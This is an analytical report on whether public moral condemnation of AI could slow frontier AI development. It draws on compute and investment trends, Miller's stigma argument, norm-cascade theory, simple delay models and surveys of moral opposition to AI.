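# Could a moral backlash against AI slow frontier progress? Evidence from stigmatised research and from the present opposition

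## What the question asks, and what frontier AI progress depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A handful of companies build the leading models.

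This report asks whether moral condemnation by the public could slow frontier AI progress. In 2023 Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, posed the question by asking whether developers would still get the staff, money, machines and permits they need if ordinary people came to regard AI research as evil. Condemnation would slow progress only if enough people condemned AI in moral terms and their condemnation affected something developers cannot do without.

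### Who builds frontier AI, and from what

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a developer makes a frontier model. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge dataset, a stage called pretraining. The developer then uses other methods, such as rewarding the model for good answers, to bring out particular abilities.

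Few organisations can afford this. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most computing power. The leading Chinese laboratories compete with them with fewer resources.

Progress sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from OpenAI's figures that its models' error in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The evaluation group METR estimates that benchmark scores at Anthropic have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

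Frontier AI progress depends on computing power, better algorithms and data, skilled people, capital, and permission to build. Any of these could be a chokepoint, meaning a necessary input that opponents can restrict, but some would be much easier to restrict than others.

Computing power, or compute, is the most physical of these inputs. Developers have increased the compute behind frontier language models about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of measurement. A site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Most laboratories do not own the compute they use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI found, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost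 entirely on such firms. A boycott of an AI laboratory's suppliers would therefore have to influence some of the world's largest companies.

A laboratory that loses a planned data centre can also try to outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-resourced developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose posts for social media feeds. This option will not last forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else hold about 80 per cent of it within five years.

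Algorithms and data are much harder to restrict, partly because nobody needs a permit to develop an idea. Researchers measure progress in them by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold saving each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that much of the saving comes from better training data. But progress in algorithms may still depend on compute, because some ideas help mainly at large scale. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind most current models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at the frontier, opponents who restricted compute would also shrink the gains from algorithms.

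Stigma would seem to affect the supply of skilled people most directly, since researchers have friends, parents and reputations, and can take other jobs. However, AI now does part of the research. Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's report on METR's findings. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own productivity poorly, so it is only a rough guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the extreme case, in which either human researchers or computers running AI can perform the tasks of AI research. The more real laboratories come to resemble that model, the less resignations will harm them and the more they will depend on compute.

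Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Developers can sustain this spending only while investors and cloud companies expect a return, so capital is a possible chokepoint with or without moral objections to AI.

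Frontier AI progress depends on legal permission. A data centre needs land, a power connection and the consent of local authorities, and opponents of data centres are now putting pressure on those authorities. Governments could also ban AI training, require a licence for it, or impose a moratorium (a temporary halt on an activity or on new permits for it).

### What makes opposition moral

Moral stigma means treating an activity, and the people and firms tied to it, as wrong and tainted, not merely risky or costly. Backlash is broader and includes any organised public opposition, whatever its motive, through opinion, protest, votes, boycotts or law.

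A town council might refuse a data centre because residents fear higher electricity bills. That is backlash, but nobody involved needs to think AI is immoral, and a discount on the bills might settle the matter. A graduate who turns down a legal job with excellent pay at an AI company because her friends would be ashamed of her is responding to stigma, which money would not remove.

Ordinary regulation differs from both. A government that requires safety tests before a product goes on sale usually accepts the product and wants it improved. Moral anger often produces laws, and laws can shape what people disapprove of, but a new AI law does not by itself show that the public has condemned AI.

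Technologies also stall without opposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two examples. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits. Discovery of new antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. A count of technologies abandoned because of public opinion has to exclude cases like these.

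Worry about risk is the hardest to separate from stigma, because the same person often has both. Researchers separate them by asking people whether they would still oppose something if it proved safe and beneficial. Opposition that a person says would remain is called consequence insensitivity. Someone who wants AI development to stop only until it is safe does not show it. Moralisation is the shift from weighing benefits and drawbacks to judging by right and wrong. A warning shot, meaning a visible accident or harm that makes a feared danger concrete, might start that shift, or it might only raise demand for better safety rules.

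The distinction matters because developers can answer worries about risk with evidence and worries about cost with money, but it is unclear what they could offer people who think the work itself is wrong. Stigma can also have what researchers call a chilling effect, in which scientists avoid lawful work, or lawful words, because they fear hostility or the loss of funding.

### Five possible outcomes

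Suppose that a strong backlash does arise. People who say that it "slowed AI" may mean quite different things.

A moral backlash could slow the training of new models, so that the next level of ability arrives later than it otherwise would. The question is about this outcome.

A moral backlash could slow the use of existing models rather than the development of better ones. Use lags behind ability even without a moral campaign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training of physicians. A hospital that refuses AI does not directly stop a laboratory from training a better model, but if enough customers refuse, revenue falls short and companies may cut spending on larger training runs.

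Displacement is the movement of restricted work to another place, funder or sector. Frontier AI looks fairly exposed to it, because its main asset, computing hardware, is easy to rent out. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now part of SpaceX). The reasons were commercial, but the deal suggests that if a developer gave up under public pressure, a competitor might rent its machines.

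A backlash could also change the direction of research without changing its speed. In 2025, developers got more of their gains from further training after pretraining, and from extra computation when a model is used, than from making models larger. A rule against very large training runs might push them to rely even more on those methods.

Finally, there may be no effect. Public hostility can be loud, sincere and widespread while every input keeps growing.

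### Counterfactual delay

Counterfactual delay is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without the backlash. It is hard to measure mainly because the arrival date without the backlash, unlike the actual one, cannot be observed and has to be estimated from a model or a comparison.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do. Their measure of ability is the time horizon: the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

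Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves use compute E, while new ideas may get harder to find as the field advances:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, and that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

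The delay then depends on how far away the milestone is. If growth halves today, an ability that was six months away arrives six months late, and one that was four years away arrives four years late. Using OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues found that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay was seven years.

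A single loss of compute, after which growth continues as before, causes much less delay. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that suddenly lost a tenth of its machines would recover in under four weeks, and one that lost half would need about five months. These estimates assume the trend continues and leave out the difficulty of finding replacements, but they show why a backlash would have to lower the rate of growth, year after year, to cause a long delay.

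The model's weak point is its assumption that compute, not research labour, limits better algorithms, and that AI cannot speed up AI research without more compute. The experimental support comes from two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. METR's findings at Anthropic cast doubt on the assumption, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there. The model's figures are better as an illustration of how delay builds up than as a forecast.

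A cancelled project is therefore weak evidence that frontier progress has slowed. The developer may have been about to drop it for lack of money or power. It may also build in the next county or rent capacity instead. Even if the capacity is gone, the loss may fall on a cloud customer who was not training frontier models. Showing delay requires tracing the loss to a particular developer and then to a later or weaker model. A hostile poll is weaker evidence still, because an opinion affects training only if the people who hold it, or politicians and executives who fear them, withhold one of the inputs.

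The baseline is also uncertain, because nobody agrees on how fast AI would progress if the public had no objections. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories could run out of spare compute within a few years, after which their growth may slow for purely economic reasons. An observer in 2029 could easily attribute that slowdown to protesters. AI's help with research speeds progress up, but the size of this effect is also disputed. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, but estimates of the acceleration itself range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*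 (2026). OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that the frontier has sped up twice. On this reading, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. When people disagree this much about how fast progress is without a backlash, a backlash that slowed it by a tenth would probably go unnoticed in the overall trend.

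### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can rerun 2026 without the opposition, so researchers need several kinds of evidence. They can use theory to explain how public condemnation might reach a chokepoint and which steps that requires, but not to estimate how often those steps occur. Surveys and experiments can measure how many people object to AI on moral grounds and whether they still object after hearing good news about it. They provide less evidence of what those people would give up to act on their objection.

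Case histories of stigmatised research record in detail who lost funding, who left and who carried on, but they usually lack a comparison, so they cannot show how the field would have grown without the pressure. Natural experiments provide a comparison when a law or an accident restricts work in one country but not in another. Researchers can then measure the difference between the two, though part of it may be work that moved elsewhere. Few such cases exist, and none involves a technology that helps with its own development.

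Comparative catalogues cover many technologies that people restrained or failed to restrain, so they are useful for finding conditions that the successes share. But the results depend heavily on which cases the compiler included, and famous bans are easier to find than little-known failures. Direct observation of the opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026 concerns AI itself. It can establish which projects stopped and which laws passed, but a data centre takes about two years to build, so much of any delay these events cause would not yet be visible.

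## The theoretical case for and against moral stigma as a brake

Miller wrote his argument for a forecasting essay contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The answer depends on how hard the technical problem is and on how much talent, money, hardware and data researchers have. Miller thought that forecasters debated the difficulty but assumed the resources would keep growing. He expected public anger to cut off some of those resources, and he set aside whether that would be good.

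### Miller's argument

On this account, the anger begins with harms from AI systems much weaker than AGI. People have learned to fear artificial minds from novels and films since *Frankenstein* in 1818, so a scandal would only need to give them a real example of what they already fear. Miller thought the most likely triggers were unemployment, sex and violence.

He expected language models to threaten office workers before manual workers, and put this 5 to 20 years away. Lawyers, accountants, teachers and programmers tend to be politically active and many have savings, and if they lost their jobs they would have time to organise. He expected sexual uses of AI to disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. His examples include chatbots that imitate a neighbour or a former lover, faked pornography of politicians, and child-shaped robots. He also thought that people might come to see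 such systems as slaves and their makers as slave traders. Criminals might use AI for violence too, by hacking cars to cause pile-ups or sending drones that use facial recognition to find and kill a particular person. AI companies would disown each case, but the public might notice that AI keeps making it easier to kill from a distance.

Miller argues that condemnation would then spread by association, because moral disgust works like contagion and people who think an activity evil also shun anything connected with it. The stigma would pass from a small AI laboratory to the large company that owns it, and then to the bank and the law firm that serve it. It would therefore reach four chokepoints: talent, funding, suppliers and law.

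Stigma would affect talent first, because researchers feel it personally. Miller imagined parents disowning them, partners leaving them and landlords refusing to rent to them. He thought AI researchers were unusually easy to stigmatise because they are used to prestige and not to being hated, whereas those who remain in fields such as behavioural genetics have learned to live with it. AI researchers can also leave easily, since game studios and cybersecurity firms want the same skills.

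Funding would shrink as ethical funds excluded AI. Rich families investing for their grandchildren would have a particular reason to avoid a technology that might kill those grandchildren. Share prices would fall, and a company like Microsoft or Google would have to sell or close its AI laboratory to save the rest of the business. Suppliers would also withdraw, including chip sellers, cloud companies, caterers and cleaners.

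Miller thought laws usually follow stigma. Governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War, and to ban human cloning after people came to find it repugnant in the 1990s. Conversely, American states legalised cannabis once its stigma had faded. If the public condemned AGI research, prosecutors might not need new laws, because they could use existing ones against reckless endangerment.

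Miller expected regulation alone to slow AI only slightly, since determined developers would evade it. He thought stigma would add enforcement that no regulator could afford. Colleagues, relatives and neighbours would report illegal research because they thought it evil, and would also shun people whose research was legal. He also thought that a worldwide agreement to stop AGI was probably impossible without worldwide stigma, and that people working on AI governance had mostly ignored this.

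One weakness in Miller's argument is that the anger may not be aimed at frontier developers. Miller's triggers for a backlash are mostly harms from the use of AI, and someone disgusted by a sexual chatbot can demand a ban on sexual chatbots without blaming the people training the next frontier model. For this reason, a reader who otherwise sympathised with Miller predicted that the backlash would come but would fail to slow the work that mattered.

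Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gave a partial answer before Miller wrote. She argued that people can obstruct a technology without understanding it. Few opponents of genetic engineering know how it works, and clumsy rules slow many things that nobody meant to slow. This seems right for broad measures, such as a limit on new data centres, but it does not apply to a narrow ban on one product, which would not affect training.

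A backlash may also come too late. Unemployment could draw the most people into it, but unemployment becomes severe only when AI can already do much of their work. Another of Miller's supporters worried that soon after most people understood that AI would take their jobs, strikes and boycotts might no longer give them any power.

### From dislike to personal cost

Even if the public comes to condemn AI research itself, people might not shun the researchers. Someone can tell a pollster that the work is wrong and still have dinner with a cousin who does it. Much of Miller's case depends on the step from dislike to shunning. He describes in detail what it would be like to be shunned, but he supports that step mainly by analogy with people the public already hates.

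A researcher leaves when the shame outweighs the pay, the interest of the work, and whatever good she thinks it will do. Higher pay would therefore keep some people in the job despite the shame. The opinions of the people she meets also matter. If most of her friends work in the same industry, she might hardly notice a large majority of the country condemning her job. Miller answered doubts about numbers by saying that a few million committed and influential people would be enough, since they would far outnumber the AI industry. That may be true of a political campaign, but disapproval from a researcher's own family can shame her more than disapproval from a million strangers.

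Grace describes how a minority could still impose a heavy penalty. Rules about which opinions people may voice in public often hold even though most people do not strongly believe in them. A committed core punishes both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish them. Others then join in to protect themselves, which increases the pressure on everyone else. If such a rule applied to AI research, a researcher's friends might keep their distance even if they had no objection to her work. But the core needs some influence over the researcher's own circle, such as her university, professional society or church. The process would probably work better on academics, whose careers depend on the good opinion of many colleagues, than on employees of a company whose managers all share the stigma.

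For stigma to slow progress, it must also personally hurt people whom developers cannot replace, and there may be fewer of them each year as AI takes over more of the research.

Investors are harder to shame than researchers. Most shareholders are anonymous, and many own AI companies through a pension or an index fund without having chosen to. When an ethical investor sells, someone else buys, and the company keeps the money it raised when it first issued the shares. A low share price hurts the company mainly when it wants to raise more, and it gives buyers who feel no shame a better return as long as profits hold up. Miller warned that such buyers might face huge losses if the stigma never faded. But weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, his own examples of industries that many investors avoid, all still attract capital.

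So stigma looks more dangerous to AI funding when it threatens profits, either by driving customers away or by making investors expect a ban. Even an investor with no moral feelings about AI would then sell, which may make this the strongest part of Miller's argument about money. He mentions it in passing, when he says that a stigmatised technology carries more regulatory risk.

### How condemnation could cross borders

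Miller's argument requires the stigma to be global. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known theory of how moral rules spread between countries. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as the behaviour people expect of a civilised state. In this theory, a successful norm goes through three stages.

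In the "norm life cycle" model, a few campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, first try to persuade governments that something normal is wrong. They need an organisation to work from, and they often behave in ways that others find shocking, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and sets off a "norm cascade", in which other governments adopt it even without pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

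Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and none did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Sixty countries supported a ban by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty that December. In both cases, the tipping point came when about a third of the world's countries had adopted the norm.

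They call this threshold tentative and say nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will. The pattern comes largely from norms that spread, so it doesn't show how likely a new one is to spread. The chapter *Norms and Norm Contestation* places the model among early work that tended to study either how campaigners change the rules around them or how those rules change governments, while holding the other fixed. In a dispute over AI, both would change at once.

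For frontier AI, which states adopt a norm matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain made land mines, and their decision to support the ban in 1997 may have helped to start the cascade. The United States refused to join, but the norm spread anyway. A norm against frontier training could not achieve its purpose without the United States, because most of the leading developers are American. A hundred countries without a frontier laboratory could condemn the work without delaying it, unless they also withheld chips, customers or money.

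The content of a norm matters too. Finnemore and Sikkink cite earlier work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who found that two kinds of norm spread especially well: those that protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, above all when the link between cause and injury is direct, and those that demand legal equality. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded across the world, while a powerful temperance movement with many of the same members did not. Campaigns against smoking likewise gained strength when people learned that smoke harms bystanders. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, disagreed. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that nobody banned, and that the taboo took hold partly because states had already prohibited poison.

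Miller's triggers differ a good deal by this test. A drone killing a child involves an innocent victim and a short causal chain. Lost jobs involve no bodily harm, and opinions about sex vary so much between cultures that disgust in one country may not spread to another. Human extinction would be the greatest bodily harm, but the causal chain from a training run to that outcome is long and experts dispute it. Clear and specific norms also tend to do better than vague ones. A limit on the size of training runs would be clear, but exceeding a numerical threshold seems unlikely to provoke moral disgust among the public.

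Even a norm that governments recognise may not change what they do. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it kept its landmines in Korea, which is evidence that it recognised the norm against them. An AI company that publishes long justifications for its work might also recognise a norm against that work and continue anyway.

### Grace's case against giving up early

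Before 2022, many people who worried that AI could cause extinction thought trying to slow AI down was hopeless. Grace argued that they had dismissed the idea with far less thought than they gave to the technical problem of making AI safe, which is also very hard. She did not claim that slowing AI was certain to be good or to work.

Her first argument is that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped. She lists about ten areas in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have held back research or use, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human genetic modification. She writes, for example, that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in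 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The list is informal, and Grace presents it as her own guess. It mixes moral stigma with safety rules and ordinary caution, and the penicillin delay involved no opposition. Still, it is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable.

She also argues that coordination does not require a world government. Many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, yet almost nobody wears them in the street, because it would seem odd. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided genetically modifying humans without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. If concern about AI arose separately in many places, similar local rules could have much the same effect as a treaty.

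Grace uses a simple game to answer the usual argument that AI is an arms race, so whoever slows down loses. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. But if building also has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten units, the expected results are as follows.

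| | The other player builds | The other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is now to copy the other. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, each should build whatever the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should build.

In such a game, moral stigma would act as a penalty for building. At a 20 per cent chance of destruction, a penalty of more than seven units would make it better to refrain whatever the other player did. A penalty between five and seven would work only if the other player also refrained. These numbers are invented, as Grace says of her own, but the game shows something that Miller's argument leaves vague, which is that the less dangerous the builders think AI is, the more stigma it takes to stop them. Each player also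 has to face the penalty, so a public that can shame only its own developers doesn't change a foreign competitor's incentives.

### Technological completion and competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that even a field nobody funds benefits from better instruments and theories elsewhere, until a tiny effort is enough to develop the technology.

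The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or people might keep developing other technologies forever and never choose that one. Bostrom allows that a reader might find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true.

People who say that resisting a technology is futile sometimes have something like this conjecture in mind, but it concerns what people eventually attain and gives no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of a month or of three centuries. Grace notes that Bostrom himself seems to reject the argument that funding cuts are pointless because someone will build the technology anyway. She also complains of a habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

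Bostrom's reasoning does pose a problem for a lasting ban. If algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today would take $1 million in three years. Even at twofold a year, the cost would fall to $125 million. So a stigma that has to stop only a handful of companies this year might later have to stop thousands of small groups. Stigma would also slow these improvements if it drove out the researchers who make them, but it would have to do so everywhere.

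Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition breaks down restraint. Historians have an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe's answer was that competition "forces us through". In his account, many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains an advantage, the others have to follow or lose resources to that group. Over a long enough period, useful technology therefore spreads even if most people dislike it. Few people notice this in daily life, because wars are rare and governments try to anticipate threats.

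Dafoe's main case is Japan, which gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his telling, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the skill. The arrangement lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853, US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more. Japan went through fifteen years of upheaval and then industrialised as fast as it could.

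Both sides can use this story. Japan restrained a valuable weapon for two hundred years, far longer than anyone in the AI debate hopes for. But it could do so only while foreigners left it alone, and the surrounding sea helped keep them away. Its choice also did not slow the development of guns elsewhere. If stigma stopped every frontier developer in one country, it would delay the world's most capable AI by about as long as competitors abroad needed to reach the point where those developers stopped. That might take somewhat longer than their current lag, since followers learn from leaders and would then have nobody to copy.

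Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that the world now shares much more of a common culture. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also treat the pressure as variable. They argue that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, and that leaders adopt foreign technology faster when they fear attack or coercion. They study the adoption of technology, which differs from inventing it at the frontier. If the same holds for frontier AI, a moral backlash would have its best chance of slowing progress when relations between the leading powers are calm, and a government that feared a rival could override public disgust in the name of national security.

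The selection argument, however, assumes that one group adopts the technology and gains from it. If stigma kept every capable group from starting, competition would produce no winner for others to copy. Dafoe's theory alone could not predict how long the restraint would last.

### Industries that flourish under stigma

One critic also raised a more practical objection to Miller. Many people think pornography is shameful, yet it is a huge industry that employs many talented people. The critic thought that weak stigma achieves very little when there is money to be made, and that condemnation of AI would have to be nearly universal, like that of incest, to hold it back.

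Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. A producer needs a couple of performers, a crew of two or three, a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment and a house for a day. An AI developer needs several skilled engineers, tens of millions of dollars, cloud computing and long-term premises, and opponents can put pressure on all of these. He agreed that someone should properly compare stigmatised industries, including gambling, drugs and guns.

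The reply is stronger now than when Miller made it. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars rather than tens of millions, and nobody can hide a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power. Falling costs weaken the reply for older models, which small groups may soon be able to reproduce, but much less for frontier models, because developers spend the savings on larger training runs.

But an industry can survive stigma even if it depends on expensive, visible inputs. Casinos need large buildings, licences and bank loans, and arms manufacturers need factories, engineers and a great deal of capital. Both survive widespread disapproval because governments permit them, tax them or buy from them. Another reader pointed Miller to cybercrime, which takes more skill than pornography and carries more stigma, yet thrives in countries where the authorities tolerate or even support it. These comparisons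 suggest that government support protects a stigmatised industry at least as much as cheap entry does. Frontier AI is easy to find and expensive to move, so a hostile government could stop it quickly, but a friendly one could protect it from nearly everything on Miller's list except staff resignations.

### How much delay a lost input causes

Suppose that stigma does take away part of an input. Let the input stand at I and multiply by a factor g each year, and let a backlash suddenly remove a share s of it. What remains is (1 − s)I. After d years of normal growth, the input has grown to (1 − s)I × g^d. It is back where it started when (1 − s) × g^d = 1, which gives

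d = −ln(1 − s) / ln(g)

From then on, the input reaches each level d years later than it would have without the backlash. If the input doubles every year and the backlash removes a tenth of it, d = 0.105 / 0.693 = 0.152 years, or about 1.8 months.

| Share removed | Input grows 1.2-fold a year | Input doubles each year | Input grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.4 weeks |
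| 50% | 3.8 years | 1 year | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 12.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

The same loss matters more for an input that grows slowly. Frontier compute belongs in the fivefold column, but the supply of first-rate researchers probably grows much more slowly. This supports Miller's choice of talent as the first chokepoint, at least until AI can do the researchers' work.

The same formula implies that a single loss must remove a share 1 − g^(−T) of an input to cause a delay of T years. If the input doubles every year, a five-year delay requires removing 97 per cent of it. Miller's critics were therefore right that a single wave of outrage would need to be close to universal to hold AI back for long.

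A backlash that keeps working slows progress much more. If it removes a further tenth of an input every year, an input that would have doubled each year grows only 1.8-fold, and a milestone that was five years away arrives almost 11 months late. So it matters a lot whether Miller is right that the stigma would last.

All these figures assume that nobody replaces the lost input elsewhere. If half of it reappears at a competitor, a 10 per cent loss becomes a 5 per cent loss, and the delay falls to under a month. Except in the case of repeated losses, the figures also assume that growth continues at its old rate. Growth could instead slow if frightened investors cut their later spending, or speed up if a shortage of chips led manufacturers to build more factories. Finally, the figures treat progress as depending on one input alone. If other inputs keep improving, they make up part of the loss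 and the true delay is shorter, unless nothing else can replace the missing input.

The share s is also harder to measure than it looks, because it has to be a share of what frontier developers use, weighted by how much each part contributes. A tenth of all AI researchers might resign, none of whom work on frontier models. Or a dozen people might leave one laboratory and take with them most of its knowledge of a crucial method.

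## Surveys and experiments on how far the public condemns AI on moral grounds

Miller's argument depends on the public thinking that AI research is evil. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but most of their questions do not distinguish people who condemn it on moral grounds from people who worry about jobs, electricity bills or safety. A few psychologists have tried to make this distinction, using a test that some of them had earlier applied to food.

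### Testing for absolute opposition

In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published a survey of American attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food. Of all respondents, 64 per cent opposed GM food and 45 per cent wanted it prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, particularly by the thought of eating GM food.

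By then American farmers already grew GM varieties on most of their maize and soya land, and they kept doing so. An industry can evidently do well in a country where nearly half the people reject its product absolutely. However, the European Union had earlier stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

Inbar, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others later applied the test to AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6 to 44 per cent.

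The researchers then tested the opponents' views in three ways. First, they repeated the test for consequence insensitivity. Second, they tested whether opponents thought a small amount of the activity was as wrong as a large amount. Someone who objects to an activity because of its harm should care about the amount, since ten polluted rivers are worse than one, but someone who thinks it is wrong in itself may not. Third, they tested whether opponents thought the activity would be wrong everywhere, because people tend to treat customs as local and moral rules as universal. Most opponents gave the moral answer on all three tests.

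If that was true for every use, between 22 and 44 per cent of Americans absolutely opposed the least popular use, and between 3 and 6 per cent absolutely opposed the most popular. So absolute opposition to AI seems no more common than absolute opposition to GM food was, and for some uses it is far rarer.

These tests may also overstate how fixed people's views are. Respondents give up nothing by saying that no benefit would change their minds, and people are not very good at predicting what would. They may also reject the premise. Someone asked to imagine harmless AI art might keep thinking about illustrators who lose their income, in which case her answer still depends on consequences.

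Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a different method. Simon Friis and James Riley had 2,357 American adults rate occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30 to 58 per cent. Only a small group of jobs, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was. This method has the opposite weakness, because people who rate the same job twice may guess that the researchers expect them to change their answer. Still, the result fits the earlier finding reasonably well. Most people's objections seem to depend on how well AI performs.

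### One general objection or many particular ones

Miller expected disgust at one use of AI to spread to everything connected with it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found some support for this using structural equation modelling, which uses people's answers to infer attitudes that researchers cannot observe directly. A model with a single underlying attitude explained the answers better than one with separate judgements about each use. Someone who condemned AI art was also likely to condemn AI in the law, even though the two carry quite different risks.

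But a general attitude need not be a moral one. Distrust of technology companies might produce a similar pattern. The model also cannot show whether people's moral reactions came before their reasons. An early version of the paper, with two studies, concluded that the moral attitudes came first and the reasons were later rationalisations. It also found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered. The summary of the newest version, which has four studies, describes a "generalized moral sentiment" but makes no claim about whether the attitudes or the reasons came first.

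Other research suggests that public acceptance of AI depends heavily on how it is used. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated applications from a list of 100, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Participants also said whether each application was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

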